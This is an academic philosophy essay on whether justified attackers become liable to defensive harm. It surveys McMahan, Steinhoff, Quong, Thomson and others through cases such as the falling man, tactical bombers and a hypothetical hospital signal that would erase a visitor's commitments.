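McMahan offers a case in which the facts justify both sides. Guards at the Colosseum tell two Roman prisoners of war that they must fight each other to the death, or the guards will kill them both. Neither man differs from the other in a way that gives him a duty to sacrifice himself. Nor can they both have that duty, because if both fulfilled it, neither would kill the other and the guards would kill them both. McMahan rules out a coin toss by supposing that they can't communicate, or that the Emperor will spare neither if he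 suspects a thrown match. Because it is better for one man to live than for both to die, each has a lesser-evil justification for trying to kill the other, at least if fighting makes it more likely that one of them survives.

Moore and Hurd deny that conscripted gladiators may kill each other, because nobody may take part in violence that serves no sufficient purpose. That is plausible for an ordinary gladiatorial show. But the purpose of McMahan's fight is to save one life out of two, and his gladiators are in much the same position as the infants on the sinking plank. By their own reasoning, Moore and Hurd should probably accept that the men may fight and deny only that either has a protected permission to win. If so, they disagree with McMahan less about what the gladiators may do than about whether to call it justified.

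The gladiator case gives Nora only limited support. A gladiator who resists the other doesn't defeat the good that justifies the fight, because one man survives whoever wins. If Nora wins, all twenty patients die, and their survival was the technician's only justification. She can't justify her resistance as the lesser evil, and McMahan notes that the villagers can't justify shooting down the bombers that way either. He used to class the bombers and the villagers with the gladiators anyway, because he thought the villagers had an agent-relative permission to defend themselves, but he has since changed his mind. So both sides can be justified, but Nora needs a different kind of justification from the gladiators'.

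### The falling man

In an example from Robert Nozick, a villain pushes an innocent man down a well. You are at the bottom, and he will crush you to death unless you vaporise him with your ray gun. If he has a gun too, may each of you shoot the other?

Steinhoff (2014), in *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors*, argues that two people may each be permitted to kill the other in self-defence. In one case, a falling man will crush you unless you vaporise him. You both have a right to life and a right to defend yourselves. But he has no right to crush you, so he poses an unjust threat, even though he is innocent and isn't doing anything. One of you can survive only by killing the other, so your rights are incompatible. Steinhoff argues that they can't both remain claim-rights, because a claim-right would put a duty on the other person not to interfere. Both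 therefore become mere liberties. You may vaporise him, he may shoot you first, and neither of you wrongs the other. In Steinhoff's terms, both of you are liable.

It is harder to see why *you* should lose your claim-right. Steinhoff appeals to reciprocity: the falling man isn't fulfilling his duty not to threaten you, so you no longer have the corresponding duty to him. That explains why he loses his claim-right against you. Your loss seems to rest entirely on the idea that incompatible claim-rights must both be lost, and one could say instead that only the falling man loses his. One could also side with Moore and Hurd, who deny that you may use the ray gun. Moore adds that the falling man may kill you to stop you.

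Steinhoff doesn't extend this analysis to justified attackers. A bomber, he says, can abort the attack, while a man falling down a well can't stop his fall. The bomber has forced the civilians below to choose between his life and theirs, which makes him liable and leaves their rights intact. Yet Steinhoff thinks the bomber may fight back if the civilians shoot at him, because the bomber's lesser-evil justification already accounted for their deaths.

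The technician resembles the bomber here because he can take his finger off the button. If Steinhoff's argument applies to values as well as lives, only the technician is liable, but both he and Nora are permitted to fight.

### Three kinds of symmetry

Philosophers who call a conflict "symmetrical" may mean that both sides are permitted to fight, that both are liable, or that both keep their rights against harm. A conflict can be symmetrical in one of these senses but not another, so authors can classify the same conflict differently. In *Justification and Liability in War*, McMahan (2008) defended his earlier view that neither bombers nor civilians are liable and that each side may defend its rights against the other.

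| Conflict | May both sides fight? | Who is liable? | Who keeps the right not to be harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladiators, according to McMahan | Yes | Neither | Both |
| Falling man, according to Steinhoff | Yes | Both | Neither |
| Bomber and civilians, according to Steinhoff | Yes | The bomber | The civilians |
| Bombers and civilians, according to McMahan in 2008 | Yes | Neither | Both |

The differences also affect what other people have reason to do. Suppose a hospital porter who has never met Nora could jam the transmitter for her. If the technician is liable, anyone has a reason of justice to help Nora. If neither is liable, the porter has no such reason, and McMahan thinks outsiders should generally stay out of such conflicts. In 2008 he allowed that there might be an exception for someone close to the victim, and perhaps for a hired bodyguard, who acts as the victim's agent,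 though he already doubted even that in a footnote to the same article.

If the technician is liable, he has no right of self-defence against Nora and may fight her only for the sake of the patients. If neither of them is liable, he may also fight her to defend himself.

### Soldiers who fight for a just cause

The largest dispute about justified attackers concerns war. Michael Walzer coined the phrase "the moral equality of combatants" for the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill one another, even if only one side's war is just. McMahan rejects this doctrine, arguing that soldiers who defend innocent people against aggression have done nothing to lose their right to life, so the aggressor's soldiers act wrongly when they kill them.

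Steinhoff used the idea of a justified attacker to defend the moral equality of combatants in most modern wars. Soldiers with a just cause nearly always kill some innocent bystanders. Even if this is justified, it wrongs the bystanders, and Steinhoff argues that it makes the soldiers liable to attack, so each side may attack the other.

McMahan replied that many soldiers go through an entire war without directly endangering an innocent person, so nobody can justify shooting them as a way to protect bystanders. Steinhoff's argument would justify killing all of them only if a soldier counted as a threat throughout the war, even while asleep. But drivers also pose a small, continuing risk to innocent people, and nobody thinks that this alone makes every driver liable to be killed. McMahan also denies that justified attackers are liable, a claim that matters well beyond war. He adds that the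 aggressor's soldiers, who helped put their own civilians in danger, would usually protect them better if they stopped fighting.

Steinhoff answered in 2012 that war is a collective activity. Soldiers who supply ammunition, maintain weapons or mark targets take part in attacks that kill bystanders, even if they never fire a shot. He thinks this is enough to make them liable, though a farmer who sells the army food is not liable. A single soldier also can't end the war by surrendering. Steinhoff's argument doesn't extend to enemy soldiers who took part in the original aggression, who he thinks may not attack those justifiably responding to it.

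The argument fails as a defence of equality between *all* combatants, and Steinhoff doesn't claim otherwise. He says many soldiers on both sides may not be liable at all. Whether the argument works for bomber crews and those who assist them depends on whether a justified attacker can be liable. But even if he is right that one can, people become liable through what they do or take part in. The technician might be liable because he sends the signal, and so might a colleague who aims the transmitter for him. A nurse on another floor would not be liable, even though she works for the same hospital and hopes he succeeds.

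### What would settle the question

The technician's justification does not by itself make it wrong for Nora to jam the transmitter. It would be wrong only if she also had a duty to let the signal through. The number of lives at stake might ground such a duty. McMahan thinks the villagers may jam the bomb doors when 100 civilians will die as a result, but he accepts that with enough lives at stake, they would have to let the bombers kill them. Nora would lose her commitments, not her life, so her threshold might be lower, and twenty patients might exceed it. A legitimate court order might also ground the duty. In either case, she would owe it to the patients or to the court not to resist.

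Whether Nora may shoot him is a separate question, because he has a right to life. If he keeps that right and she has no justification for infringing it, she may not shoot him, even if she has no duty to let the signal through.

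## Does a justified interferer lose the right not to be harmed?

If the technician loses his right to life by deciding to erase Nora's commitments, she doesn't wrong him by shooting him, though she may still wrong the patients.

The gun is a poor test of whether the technician keeps his right not to be harmed, because using it would doom twenty patients, and death may be too much to inflict on anyone in defence of commitments. The mirror is a better test, because it would take away the technician's own commitments without any patient dying. If he is liable to lose his commitments and Nora is not liable to lose hers, justice favours her.

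### From violations to infringements

Judith Thomson argued in 1991 that a person has no right not to be killed by you if they will violate your right not to be killed unless you kill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence explains her reasoning with the example of a man falling down a well towards you. He has no right to kill you, so he has a duty not to. If he lands on you, he fails in that duty and violates your right. Because he is about to do this, he has no right not to be killed, even if he is not at fault and is not acting at all.

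Critics object that Thomson's reasoning implies that a falling stone has duties and violates rights, since a stone has no right to kill you either. Thomson could limit her claim to moral agents, who sometimes fail in a duty without doing anything, as when someone forgets a lunch they promised to attend. A harder case for her is a person who innocently blocks your escape from a fire. If someone who blocks it maliciously violates your right, and violating a right takes no agency, then the innocent person violates it too. Yet Thomson denies that you may harm innocent people who are merely in the way.

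The main difficulty for Nora is that Thomson's account covers only violations and, as McMahan points out, does not address defence against permissible infringements. Because it is presented as a complete account of self-defence and gives no reason to think the bombers liable, he takes it to imply that they are not. Someone who wants to show that they are liable has to add to the account.

The addition would be fairly natural. Thomson's reasoning depends on a person failing in a duty to someone else, and the technician is about to fail in a duty to Nora. He has an excellent reason, but the falling man loses his right despite an excellent excuse. If failing in the duty is what matters, it would be odd if someone who failed in it deliberately kept more rights than someone who merely fell.

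The philosopher Adam Hosein makes this addition, writing that people become liable "when they are going to either violate or infringe a right" (quoted in Ferzan's review for *Jotwell*). He also defends a principle of just beneficence, on which anyone who distributes a harm in order to help others must distribute it as justice requires. The principle rests on the idea that people should bear the harm from their own beneficence instead of passing it on. The technician chose to carry out the rescue and Nora didn't, so the harm from it should fall on him if it can.

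On Hosein's view, the villagers must let the raid succeed for the sake of the 100 civilians, but they may shift the harm to the airmen if they can do so without thwarting the raid. Applied to the hospital case, his view implies that Nora may raise the mirror but may not jam the transmitter.

Ferzan draws a surprising consequence from this. Suppose a man can turn a trolley away from five people and towards either one stranger or two people he despises, and he chooses the two. On Hosein's view, the two may shoot him so that his body lands on the levers and sends the trolley towards the stranger. Ferzan suspects that a person who ignores the less harmful track was never justified. That would explain why the two may shoot him, and no justified person would be liable. Her suspicion would also apply to a technician who aimed the signal at Nora's implant when he could have aimed it at his own, but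 not to the technician in the Signal case, who had no such choice.

### Who could attack the bombers?

The encyclopedia lists Steinhoff, Rodin, Hosein and Kaila Draper among those who think justified threateners are liable. On this view, anyone who poses a threat of unjust harm is liable, even if they are justified in posing it. Steinhoff adds that the bomber, unlike the falling man, could have turned back.

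McMahan argues that this view has consequences few people would accept. He holds that nobody has a right to fight off a harm to which they are liable. So if the airmen are liable, the villagers may kill them in self-defence, but the airmen may not kill the villagers to defend themselves. McMahan can't find a difference between the two groups that would explain this. Even if the villagers also have a justification, the only difference is that the airmen attacked first, which they were justified in doing.

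McMahan calls it "doubtfully coherent" to say that the airmen lose their right not to be attacked but keep their right to defend themselves. He thinks liability is a matter of distributing an unavoidable harm justly, and that nobody can have a right to harm other people to stop them from distributing it more justly. But he allows that a liable person may sometimes fight for another reason. Suppose a terrorist is about to commit a murder, and a police sniper is about to shoot him. The terrorist has also decided, on moral grounds, to disarm a bomb that will otherwise kill hundreds of people the next day. If nobody else can prevent the explosion, he has a lesser-evil justification for killing the sniper, even though he is liable to be shot.

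Steinhoff's bomber, who is liable but may shoot back for the sake of his mission, is in a similar position. McMahan accepts that the airmen might have such a justification even if they were liable. The disagreement matters most once the mission is safe. Suppose the patients have already recovered when the technician sees Nora lift the mirror. If he is liable, he has no right to knock it out of her hand, and there are no patients left to protect. He must therefore lose his deepest commitments because he saved twenty people. That seems harsh, but if he may stop her, Nora loses her own deepest commitments because she visited a hospital.

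McMahan next considers whether outsiders may intervene. Reasons that come from a person's liability seem to apply to everyone, so if the airmen are liable, neutral strangers could kill them to protect the villagers, unless the need to save the 100 civilians rules this out. The same justification would extend even to the airmen's compatriots and allies. The airmen would have no right to defend themselves against the strangers. Yet the airmen are risking their lives for impartial moral reasons, while the villagers would be acting out of self-interest. McMahan finds it implausible that strangers may take the villagers' side while the airmen may not defend themselves.

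It would also extend to the enemy soldiers who threaten the 100 civilians and whose wrongdoing made the raid necessary. To set aside the objection that these soldiers may not shoot because the civilians would then die, McMahan supposes that they have a change of heart and can make sure the civilians survive whatever happens, but can't tell the airmen. The soldiers can shoot down the plane and save the five villagers, or hold their fire and let the debris kill the villagers. If the airmen are liable, the soldiers presumably ought to shoot. McMahan thinks they ought not to, because they would be intentionally killing five people who are acting justifiably and are there only because of the soldiers' own wrongdoing.

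Suppose Victor, who sabotaged the implants, repents and faces a similar choice, holding the mirror in Nora's place. If the technician is liable, it seems Victor should turn the mirror on him, although the technician is there only to repair the damage Victor did. That sounds wrong, but some of the discomfort comes from letting Victor decide who suffers for his crime, and Nora is as much his victim as the technician is.

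Steinhoff replies that McMahan misreads him, because he never claimed that everyone is justified in attacking a person who is liable to everyone. If the airmen are liable, killing them doesn't violate their rights, but an enemy soldier would still need a justification, such as protecting relatives or compatriots. This answer works well for strangers who would stop the 100 civilians from being saved. It helps less with the repentant soldiers, because saving five innocent villagers is a strong reason to shoot. If the 100 civilians are safe and the airmen have lost their right not to be killed, it is hard to see what would still forbid shooting.

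Another reply is that the airmen lose their right only against some people. They might lose it against the villagers, the villagers' families and neutral strangers, but keep it against their own allies and the enemy soldiers. McMahan objects that such a list is complicated and ad hoc. On a simpler version, the technician loses his right against Nora alone. But then his "liability" would be hard to distinguish from an agent-relative permission that Nora has because of what is at stake for her.

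### Who owes Nora compensation?

Steinhoff's main evidence for liability is who owes whom compensation afterwards. If the bomber kills civilians, he argues, their relatives can demand compensation from him or his government. If the civilians shoot him down first, it would be outrageous for his relatives to demand compensation from them, since they could answer that he attacked them and they merely defended themselves. Steinhoff concludes that the bomber wrongs the civilians and they don't wrong him, so he has no right against being shot.

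This argument combines the claim that the interferer owes the victim compensation with the claim that a victim who resists successfully owes the interferer none. A claim to compensation doesn't always bring a right to resist, although some people infer the second from the first. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, homeowners can claim compensation when the authorities demolish their houses to make way for a road, but it doesn't follow that they may use force to stop the demolition. The example is weaker evidence about Nora's case, because she stands to lose much more than a house and no public authority has ordered the signal.

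McMahan questions whether the interferer owes compensation at all. In his example, a passer-by finds a diabetic in a coma who will die within minutes without insulin. The owner of the house across the street has plenty but isn't home, so the passer-by breaks in, takes some and saves the diabetic's life. The law would make her pay for the damage and the insulin, and many people think she also has a moral duty to pay. If they are right, a justified act can make a person liable to pay compensation, and perhaps liable to defensive harm too.

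McMahan considers the reply that these two kinds of liability differ. Making the passer-by pay afterwards doesn't stop the rescue, whereas letting the owner attack her would. Even if she owes him money, it would have been wrong for him to use harmful force to keep his insulin if he had been at home and reluctant to share it.

McMahan's other reply is that the passer-by owes nothing. Ideally, everyone would contribute to a fund for people who suffer such bad luck, in proportion to income or wealth. Without such a fund, the diabetic should pay, because he gained from the owner's loss and will still be much better off after paying in full. His duty is one of justice, not liability, since he was unconscious and did nothing. If he can't pay, charging the passer-by for the whole loss is no fairer than leaving it with the owner, since she has already given up her time. McMahan thinks it might then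 be fairest for the passer-by and the owner to split the loss, but he thinks nobody could permissibly force her to pay her half.

By this reasoning, the twenty patients should compensate Nora, if anything can make up for her loss, because she loses her commitments for their benefit. Her claim to compensation would then be no evidence that the technician is liable.

Steinhoff thinks the insulin case is irrelevant, because the passer-by steals but doesn't kill or maim anyone. He accepts that justification sometimes excludes liability to defensive harm, but denies that it does so when the justified act kills or maims innocent people. He believes there is a moral threshold between such harms and minor ones, because nobody can reasonably expect innocent people to sacrifice life or limb for strangers. In German law, this premise is the reason necessity never justifies killing or maiming an innocent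 person. Steinhoff doesn't think that conclusion follows. He thinks such killings can be justified when enough is at stake, but that nobody can reasonably expect the victims not to fight back.

McMahan considers a version in which the owner would lose so much that he would have no duty to give up what the diabetic needs. He thinks the passer-by could still be justified in taking it, and that the owner may try to thwart her, but not by seriously harming her. This version is closer to Nora's case, since she has no duty to give up her commitments either. But someone who thinks the villagers may shoot the airmen might not share McMahan's intuition.

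It is unclear which side of Steinhoff's threshold Nora's case falls on. The signal doesn't kill or maim her, so applying his claim to her extends it. But his reason for the threshold seems to apply, because the Signal case assumes she has no duty to make this sacrifice for the patients. A signal that only lowered her mood for an afternoon would be more like taking the insulin. So on Steinhoff's account, whether the technician is liable may depend on how much of Nora's mind he is about to change.

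The other half of the compensation argument is harder for McMahan to answer. Many people would say that if Nora uses the mirror and the technician loses his commitments, she owes him no compensation. But if he still had his right, it seems she should owe him something for acting against it.

Helen Frowe, who denies that the bombers are liable, accepts that only the civilians could claim compensation. Steinhoff reports her suggestion that the pilots' government owes the civilians compensation for deciding to sacrifice them. Steinhoff replies that a government owes people compensation for harming them, not for deciding to harm them. If the technician decided to send the signal and then changed his mind, he would owe Nora nothing.

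Frowe also describes pilots who have destroyed their target without hurting any civilians. On the way home, a storm hurls their planes towards a group of civilians, who can survive only by blowing up the planes. The civilians would owe no compensation, but Frowe thinks the pilots are not liable, because they aren't morally responsible for the threat. Steinhoff replies that this assumes liability requires responsibility, which he denies. Even if it does, the pilots may be responsible. McMahan holds that a careful driver whose car goes out of control through freak bad luck is liable, because he chose to drive and knew that this carried a tiny risk to others. Steinhoff sees no relevant difference between that driver and the pilots. He adds that it seems incoherent to say the civilians wrong the pilots but owe them nothing.

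That combination may be coherent. Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, distinguishes losing a right from losing the "perks" that usually come with it, such as the standing to complain or claim compensation. He developed the distinction for people who only seem dangerous, such as a bluffer with an unloaded gun. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks they keep their right not to be harmed but lose its perks, including permission to fight back and a claim to other people's help.

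The technician isn't bluffing, so it would take a further argument to show that he loses the benefits that usually come with his right. But if someone can lose those benefits and still have the right, the fact that Nora owes him nothing wouldn't prove that he had no right. The compensation argument fits liability well, but it also fits other explanations.

### What makes a person liable?

These disputes stem from a disagreement about why anyone becomes liable. According to the encyclopedia, McMahan holds that liability follows the just distribution of harm, and that justice gives no reason to direct unavoidable harm towards people who act with justification. Hosein also appeals to justice, but thinks it favours making rescuers bear the harm their rescues involve. McMahan allows that a rescuer might still be liable if his own earlier wrongdoing made the rescue necessary, or if he had a professional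 duty to bear the harm. For example, a hospital technician hired on the understanding that he would accept such harm himself, as firefighters accept some risk of burns, could be liable when a passing volunteer would not be.

Jonathan Quong bases liability on how people treat one another's rights. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a homeowner has heard on the news that a murderer has escaped from prison. When the murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell, she aims a shotgun at him. Her evidence makes this permissible, but only on the assumption that he has no right against being shot. Quong thinks she is liable because she treats him as if he lacked a right that he has. The careful driver makes no such assumption. Quong denies that the driver is liable, because he thinks prudent driving is a justified practice and pedestrians have no right that others refrain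 from it.

The technician isn't liable on Quong's account either, because his reason for sending the signal doesn't depend on Nora's lacking a right. He can accept that she has one and still think that twenty lives override it.

Steinhoff doubts that this should protect the technician. Overriding someone's right to life is also grave, and he thinks it may be grave enough to make the person who does it liable. Quong appeals to reciprocity, the idea that our claims on others depend partly on how we treat them. But Steinhoff points out that people can lose rights without disrespecting anyone. A publisher who goes bankrupt and can no longer publish a book loses the exclusive right to publish it, and drivers who go blind lose the right to drive. Similarly, the technician might lose a right by failing in his duty to Nora, however much he respects her.

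The encyclopedia summarises further objections to Quong that David Clark raised in 2026. Clark argues that a person can also be liable because of a mistake about whether an action endangers anybody. A technician might test his transmitter because he wrongly believes nobody is in range. He doesn't treat Nora as if she had no rights, because he doesn't know she is there, but he may still be liable. Clark also objects that Quong can't hold people liable when they wrongly believe they have a lesser-evil justification. A technician who misreads the charts and wrongly thinks the patients are in danger might accept that Nora has a right but think their lives outweigh it. It would be surprising if she had to treat him exactly like a technician who was correct.

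Clark also argues that the best reading of treating someone "as if" they lacked rights supports Thomson's account rather than Quong's. That would not settle Nora's case, because Thomson's account covers only violations. The technician who misread the charts violates Nora's right, while the one who read them correctly only infringes it. Clark's examples show that a person can be liable for a mistake, but the technician in the Signal case hasn't made one.

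Most theories assume that people become liable only by threatening to wrong someone. Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, propose instead that a person is liable for an act only if it is impermissible, all things considered. A justified act is permissible, so someone who justifiably turns a trolley onto one person to save many is not liable, even though he wrongs that person. Likewise, the technician who read the charts correctly isn't liable, while the one who misread them can be.

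Bowen and Goodrich's main example is Alma, who can deplete resources or conserve them. If she depletes them, life will be slightly better for the next century but much worse several centuries later. The people alive then will still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if she had conserved the resources. Bowen and Goodrich argue that she therefore wrongs nobody by depleting them, but that she still acts impermissibly. It seems that we could harm her to some extent to stop her without wronging her. In another example, they assume for the sake of argument that animals have no rights. A man about to torture his cat for fun would then wrong nobody, but you could still stamp on his foot to stop him.

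If these judgements are right, a person can be liable without wronging anyone. It doesn't follow that someone who *permissibly* wrongs another person can't be liable. A defender of Steinhoff could accept both examples and say that a person can become liable either by acting impermissibly or by infringing a right.

Bowen and Goodrich support their own condition by suggesting that Alma loses her right because she disregards weighty moral reasons that make her act impermissible. The technician hasn't disregarded any such reasons, since he weighed Nora's right against twenty lives and chose correctly. This explanation works well for people who choose what they do, but it is less convincing to anyone who thinks the falling man is liable, because he hasn't disregarded any reasons either.

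The technician probably keeps his right not to be harmed. The compensation argument has several possible explanations, and only one of them makes him liable. If he is liable, he also has to submit to the mirror after saving twenty people, even if Victor is holding it. The case for liability is still serious, because he places the burden of his rescue on someone who never agreed to bear it.

### May a stranger help Nora?

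Suppose Nora can't reach the mirror, but the hospital porter can. Thomson thinks the permission to defend others goes "hand-in-hand" with the permission to defend oneself, because anyone may act on the fact that an attacker has lost a right. If the technician is liable, the porter doesn't wrong him by turning the mirror on him, and saving Nora's commitments is a good reason to do it. If the technician isn't liable, the porter has to choose between two people who both have a right to keep their commitments. Nora's loss would be no greater than the technician's, so the porter can't justify turning the mirror as the lesser evil. If ten visitors were standing behind the mirror with her, he might have a lesser-evil justification of his own.

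The jammer is different, because the patients will die if anyone uses it. McMahan thinks a neutral stranger may not jam the bomb doors to save five villagers when 100 civilians will die as a result. A stranger might even be permitted to stop the villagers from jamming the doors, though not by killing them. By the same reasoning, the porter may not jam the transmitter for Nora, and he may perhaps unplug her jammer. Whether the technician is liable makes little difference here, since the main objection to jamming is that the patients would die.

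Nora can also turn down the porter's help. According to the encyclopedia, several theorists think nobody may defend a person who validly refuses to be defended. On Clark's version, victims have a special power to restore their attacker's right against harm by refusing a stranger's protection. So even if the technician is liable, Nora may choose to lose her faith rather than see him lose his, and the porter must then leave the mirror alone.

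If the technician isn't liable, the porter must not use it, even if Nora begs him to. Nora may use it herself only if her own stake gives her a permission the porter doesn't have.

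## May a person harm the interferer for their own sake, even if the interferer keeps that right?

A permission that Nora has and the porter lacks would be agent-relative. It couldn't rest on the technician being liable to harm, or on that harm being the lesser evil. But Nora could still argue that the commitments are hers, and that morality lets people put themselves first to some extent.

Most people accept a mild version of this idea. You may refuse to save a stranger's life if you would lose both legs doing it, even though a life matters more than a pair of legs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuel Scheffler and others explained such refusals by appealing to an agent-relative prerogative, which is a permission to give your own interests extra weight. Shelly Kagan objected that it is hard to limit this extra weight to refusals to help. If your legs count for more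 when you decide whether to help someone, they should also count for more when you decide whether to push someone out of your way. Kagan meant this as a reason to doubt prerogatives, but several philosophers of self-defence, including Jonathan Quong, accept that the extra weight also applies to harming people.

### A parent at the switch

In Quong's main example, Man on the Track, a runaway trolley is about to kill your child. You can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill a trapped man. Quong thinks you may do so, even though the man has done nothing to lose his right to life and killing one person to save one is not the lesser evil. He needs an example like this because he admits that a single life, even your own, seems too little to justify infringing someone's right not to be killed. If you may divert the trolley, partiality can sometimes justify infringing that right even when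 doing so doesn't save more lives. He then applies the idea to a bomber and the civilians below, and concludes that each side may infringe the other's rights in self-defence. In an interview with Public Ethics Radio, he described the permission as covering "some serious harm" to ourselves as well as death, so it might extend to someone in Nora's position.

Steinhoff agrees that you may divert the trolley, but he bases this on parents' duty to protect their children. You would have that duty even if you wanted your child dead to get your late spouse's money. Nobody has such a duty to themselves. For instance, you can waive your own right to life, but not your child's. Steinhoff adds that diverting a trolley redirects an existing threat, whereas firing a ray gun at a falling man creates a new one.

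Steinhoff's Tiger case removes the parental duty and leaves only the value that someone places on a life. You are a devoted fan of Albert, a rock star you have never met, and would die to save him. A tiger is chasing Albert and a man called Bernie towards a boat that can carry only one of them. Bernie is faster, so you shoot him in the head and Albert escapes. Steinhoff calls this murder or manslaughter, and few people would disagree.

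Tiger shows that caring intensely about a life doesn't make it permissible to kill for it. Quong's final principle, however, lets you infringe someone's rights when this is necessary to defend "something that belongs to you", provided the harm is proportionate and you could have kept the thing if the other person and all their property had not been there. Tiger is less effective against this principle because Albert doesn't belong to his fans. Steinhoff therefore suggests a version in which Albert has the gun and shoots Bernie in the back. Quong might answer that the faster runner has the better claim to the boat.

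That answer fails in Steinhoff's Vial case. Benita and Carl, who is unconscious, each need an injection of a rare drug. Benita has bought the only dose and left it in the hospital's fridge, but the staff wrongly believe it is Carl's. She smothers him with a cushion so the doctors will give it to her. The drug belongs to Benita, she uses nothing of Carl's, and she would have kept the drug if he had never been there. Quong's principle therefore seems to permit the killing, but the killing is plainly wrong.

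An obvious repair would be to let a person harm only someone who threatens them. Carl threatens nobody, while the technician is about to erase Nora's commitments. But then Nora's permission would depend on what the technician is about to do to her as well as on what she stands to lose.

### Defence against being wronged

An earlier defence of the permission had this feature. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) discusses a forerunner of Tactical Bombers, with a lone bomber and an unspecified number of civilians. He finds it hard to believe that the civilians may not shoot the bomber down, unless the mission is so important that they must sacrifice themselves for it. It also seems to him that the bomber may kill them first to defend himself, so liability can't explain both judgements.

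McMahan proposed instead that people may use necessary and proportionate force to avoid being wronged, even when the person who will wrong them is justified. The bomber will wrong the civilians if he drops the bomb, but he keeps his right to life, so they will wrong him if they shoot him down. Each side may therefore fight the other, and outsiders must stay neutral. McMahan allowed that the limits on force might be stricter against a justified infringement than against a violation.

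On this version, Nora's permission would come from the wrong the technician is about to do her, so she would have no permission if Rainey is right that mental integrity is only a liberty. McMahan noticed that the proposal also has the awkward consequence of protecting the bomber, who has an excellent reason for what he does, less well than someone who merely falls. The falling man isn't responsible for landing on you, so he doesn't wrong you, and you may not kill him on this ground.

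### The wobbly bridge

By 2014, McMahan had concluded that the villagers probably may not shoot down the plane, though he didn't claim to have decisive arguments. His main worry, which he first raised in 1994, was that if the special importance people's own lives have to them permits them to kill someone who isn't liable, it is unclear why they may not kill an innocent bystander to save themselves. The encyclopedia's version of this worry is whether a starving person may eat a baby.

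A natural answer relies on Warren Quinn's distinction between eliminative and opportunistic harm. Harm is eliminative when it removes an obstacle or threat that the victim presents, and opportunistic when the agent benefits from the victim's presence. We can usually tell which by imagining that the victim had never been there. Without the technician, Nora would keep her commitments, so shooting him would be eliminative. But if she dragged him in front of her so that his implant absorbed the signal, she would need him there, and the harm would be opportunistic. Harming people by using them seems especially hard to justify, so perhaps a person may give their own life extra weight but may not use anyone to save it. This would rule out eating the baby but still allow the villagers to shoot.

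McMahan tests this answer with an example from Judith Thomson. A murderer is chasing you, and you can escape only over a narrow, wobbly public bridge. A woman is sitting in the middle, enjoying the view. If you run onto the bridge, the movement will throw her to her death. In a second version, you have to shake the bridge deliberately to get her off it. Few people think you may do either. Yet you don't use the woman in either version, since you would escape more easily if she weren't there. A permission limited only by the rule against using people would therefore allow you to kill her.

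Quong replies that you can use a person by using something they have a claim to. The bridge can hold only one person at a time, so stepping onto any part of it amounts to taking all of it. The woman was there first, so anyone who runs onto the bridge takes space that is hers for the moment.

McMahan accepts the general point about property. If two people need a medicine and one of them owns it, the other uses the owner by seizing it. But he finds the claim about the bridge strained, because sitting on a public bridge doesn't give anyone a comparable right to the space. Even if you owned the bridge, he says, you would not be allowed to shake her off it. That seems right. Shaking her off is wrong because it kills her, and it would be almost as wrong if she were trespassing.

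Quong's reply also requires us to know who has a claim to what before we can tell whether someone is using another person. *The scope of the means principle* argues that questions about who owns what do not come before the ethics of defensive harm, and that each informs the other. The order matters to Nora because Quong's principle protects her commitments only if they already belong to her in the relevant sense.

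Helen Frowe tries to explain the bridge case differently. She accepts that you may not kill the woman, but denies that the woman is a bystander, because her position contributes to the danger you are in. On Frowe's definition, harming a bystander always involves using them. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, replies that whatever we call the woman, killing her removes an obstacle and is still wrong. If so, a killing can't be permissible merely because it is eliminative. The dispute concerns people who bear no responsibility for the danger, such as drugged child soldiers, but McMahan's point also applies to the argument that Nora may shoot the technician simply because she wouldn't be using him.

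### Five airmen or six bystanders

McMahan's other argument begins by supposing that the villagers may shoot down the plane, intentionally killing five people who are not liable. Most people who think intentions matter believe that killing intentionally is considerably harder to justify than killing as a side effect. So if the villagers' special concern for their own lives justifies intentionally killing five people, it should also justify killing somewhat more than five as a side effect. It then seems that they may jam the plane's bomb doors, leaving the crew unharmed, even if the only way to do so kills six innocent bystanders. Yet hardly anyone thinks people may kill a larger number of bystanders to save themselves, even as a side effect. McMahan concludes that the villagers may not shoot down the plane.

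The argument would work with numbers other than six, provided that intentional killing is harder to justify than killing as a side effect by a large enough margin to cover one extra death. For six deaths instead of five, a margin of about a fifth would be enough if the objections simply add up from person to person. With a single defender, the margin would have to be larger. Suppose Nora has a transmitter that can erase the technician's commitments, including his resolve to save the patients, so that he would lose interest and put his device down. Alternatively, she can jam his device in a way that erases the commitments of two other visitors. Intended harm would have to be about twice as hard to justify to cover the second victim. But the argument hardly needs the second visitor, since many people think you may not inflict on even one bystander, as a side effect, the same harm you are trying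 to escape.

Nora's best reply is that the technician, unlike the other visitors, is about to wrong her. On McMahan's 2005 proposal, she was permitted only to defend herself against being wronged, not to harm whoever stood in the way. I think McMahan could have given this reply. It also explains the bridge case, since the woman enjoying the view isn't about to wrong anyone.

However, if the technician keeps his right in full, we still need to explain why it is easier to override than a visitor's. One could say that what he is about to do weakens his right against Nora, but that is close to saying he is partly liable. Or one could say that his right is as strong as ever, but that defending oneself against a wrong is a weightier reason than preserving oneself. The second answer is coherent, but it does more to restate the intuition McMahan came to distrust than to support it.

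Not everyone thinks he was right to change his mind. In *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, Steinhoff objects that the new position leaves innocent civilians with no right of self-defence against people who will infringe their rights, which he finds extremely implausible. Quong, in *The morality of defensive force*, still holds that a prerogative to favour one's own life can sometimes justify self-defence. The six-bystander argument seems strong against a permission that rests only on what the defender stands to lose, but weaker against one that also requires that the target is about to wrong the defender.

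### When the rescue no longer depends on the airmen

McMahan describes four ways the villagers could save themselves that would leave the airmen dead but the 100 civilians alive. The hospital counterparts in the table extend his cases, and in them the technician loses his commitments instead of his life.

| How the villagers save themselves | How this harms the airmen | McMahan's verdict | Hospital counterpart |
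|---|---|---|---|
| They make the plane crash onto the target | It uses them | Not permitted | Nora reroutes the rescue signal through the technician's implant |
| They fly the plane into the falling debris | It uses them | Not permitted | Nora pulls the technician in front of her as a shield |
| They set off an explosion that deflects the debris and destroys the plane | As a side effect, through a new threat | Probably not permitted | Nora sets off a pulse that cancels the signal near her and erases his commitments |
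| They deflect the debris, which then hits the plane | As a side effect, by redirecting the same threat | Uncertain | Nora raises the mirror |

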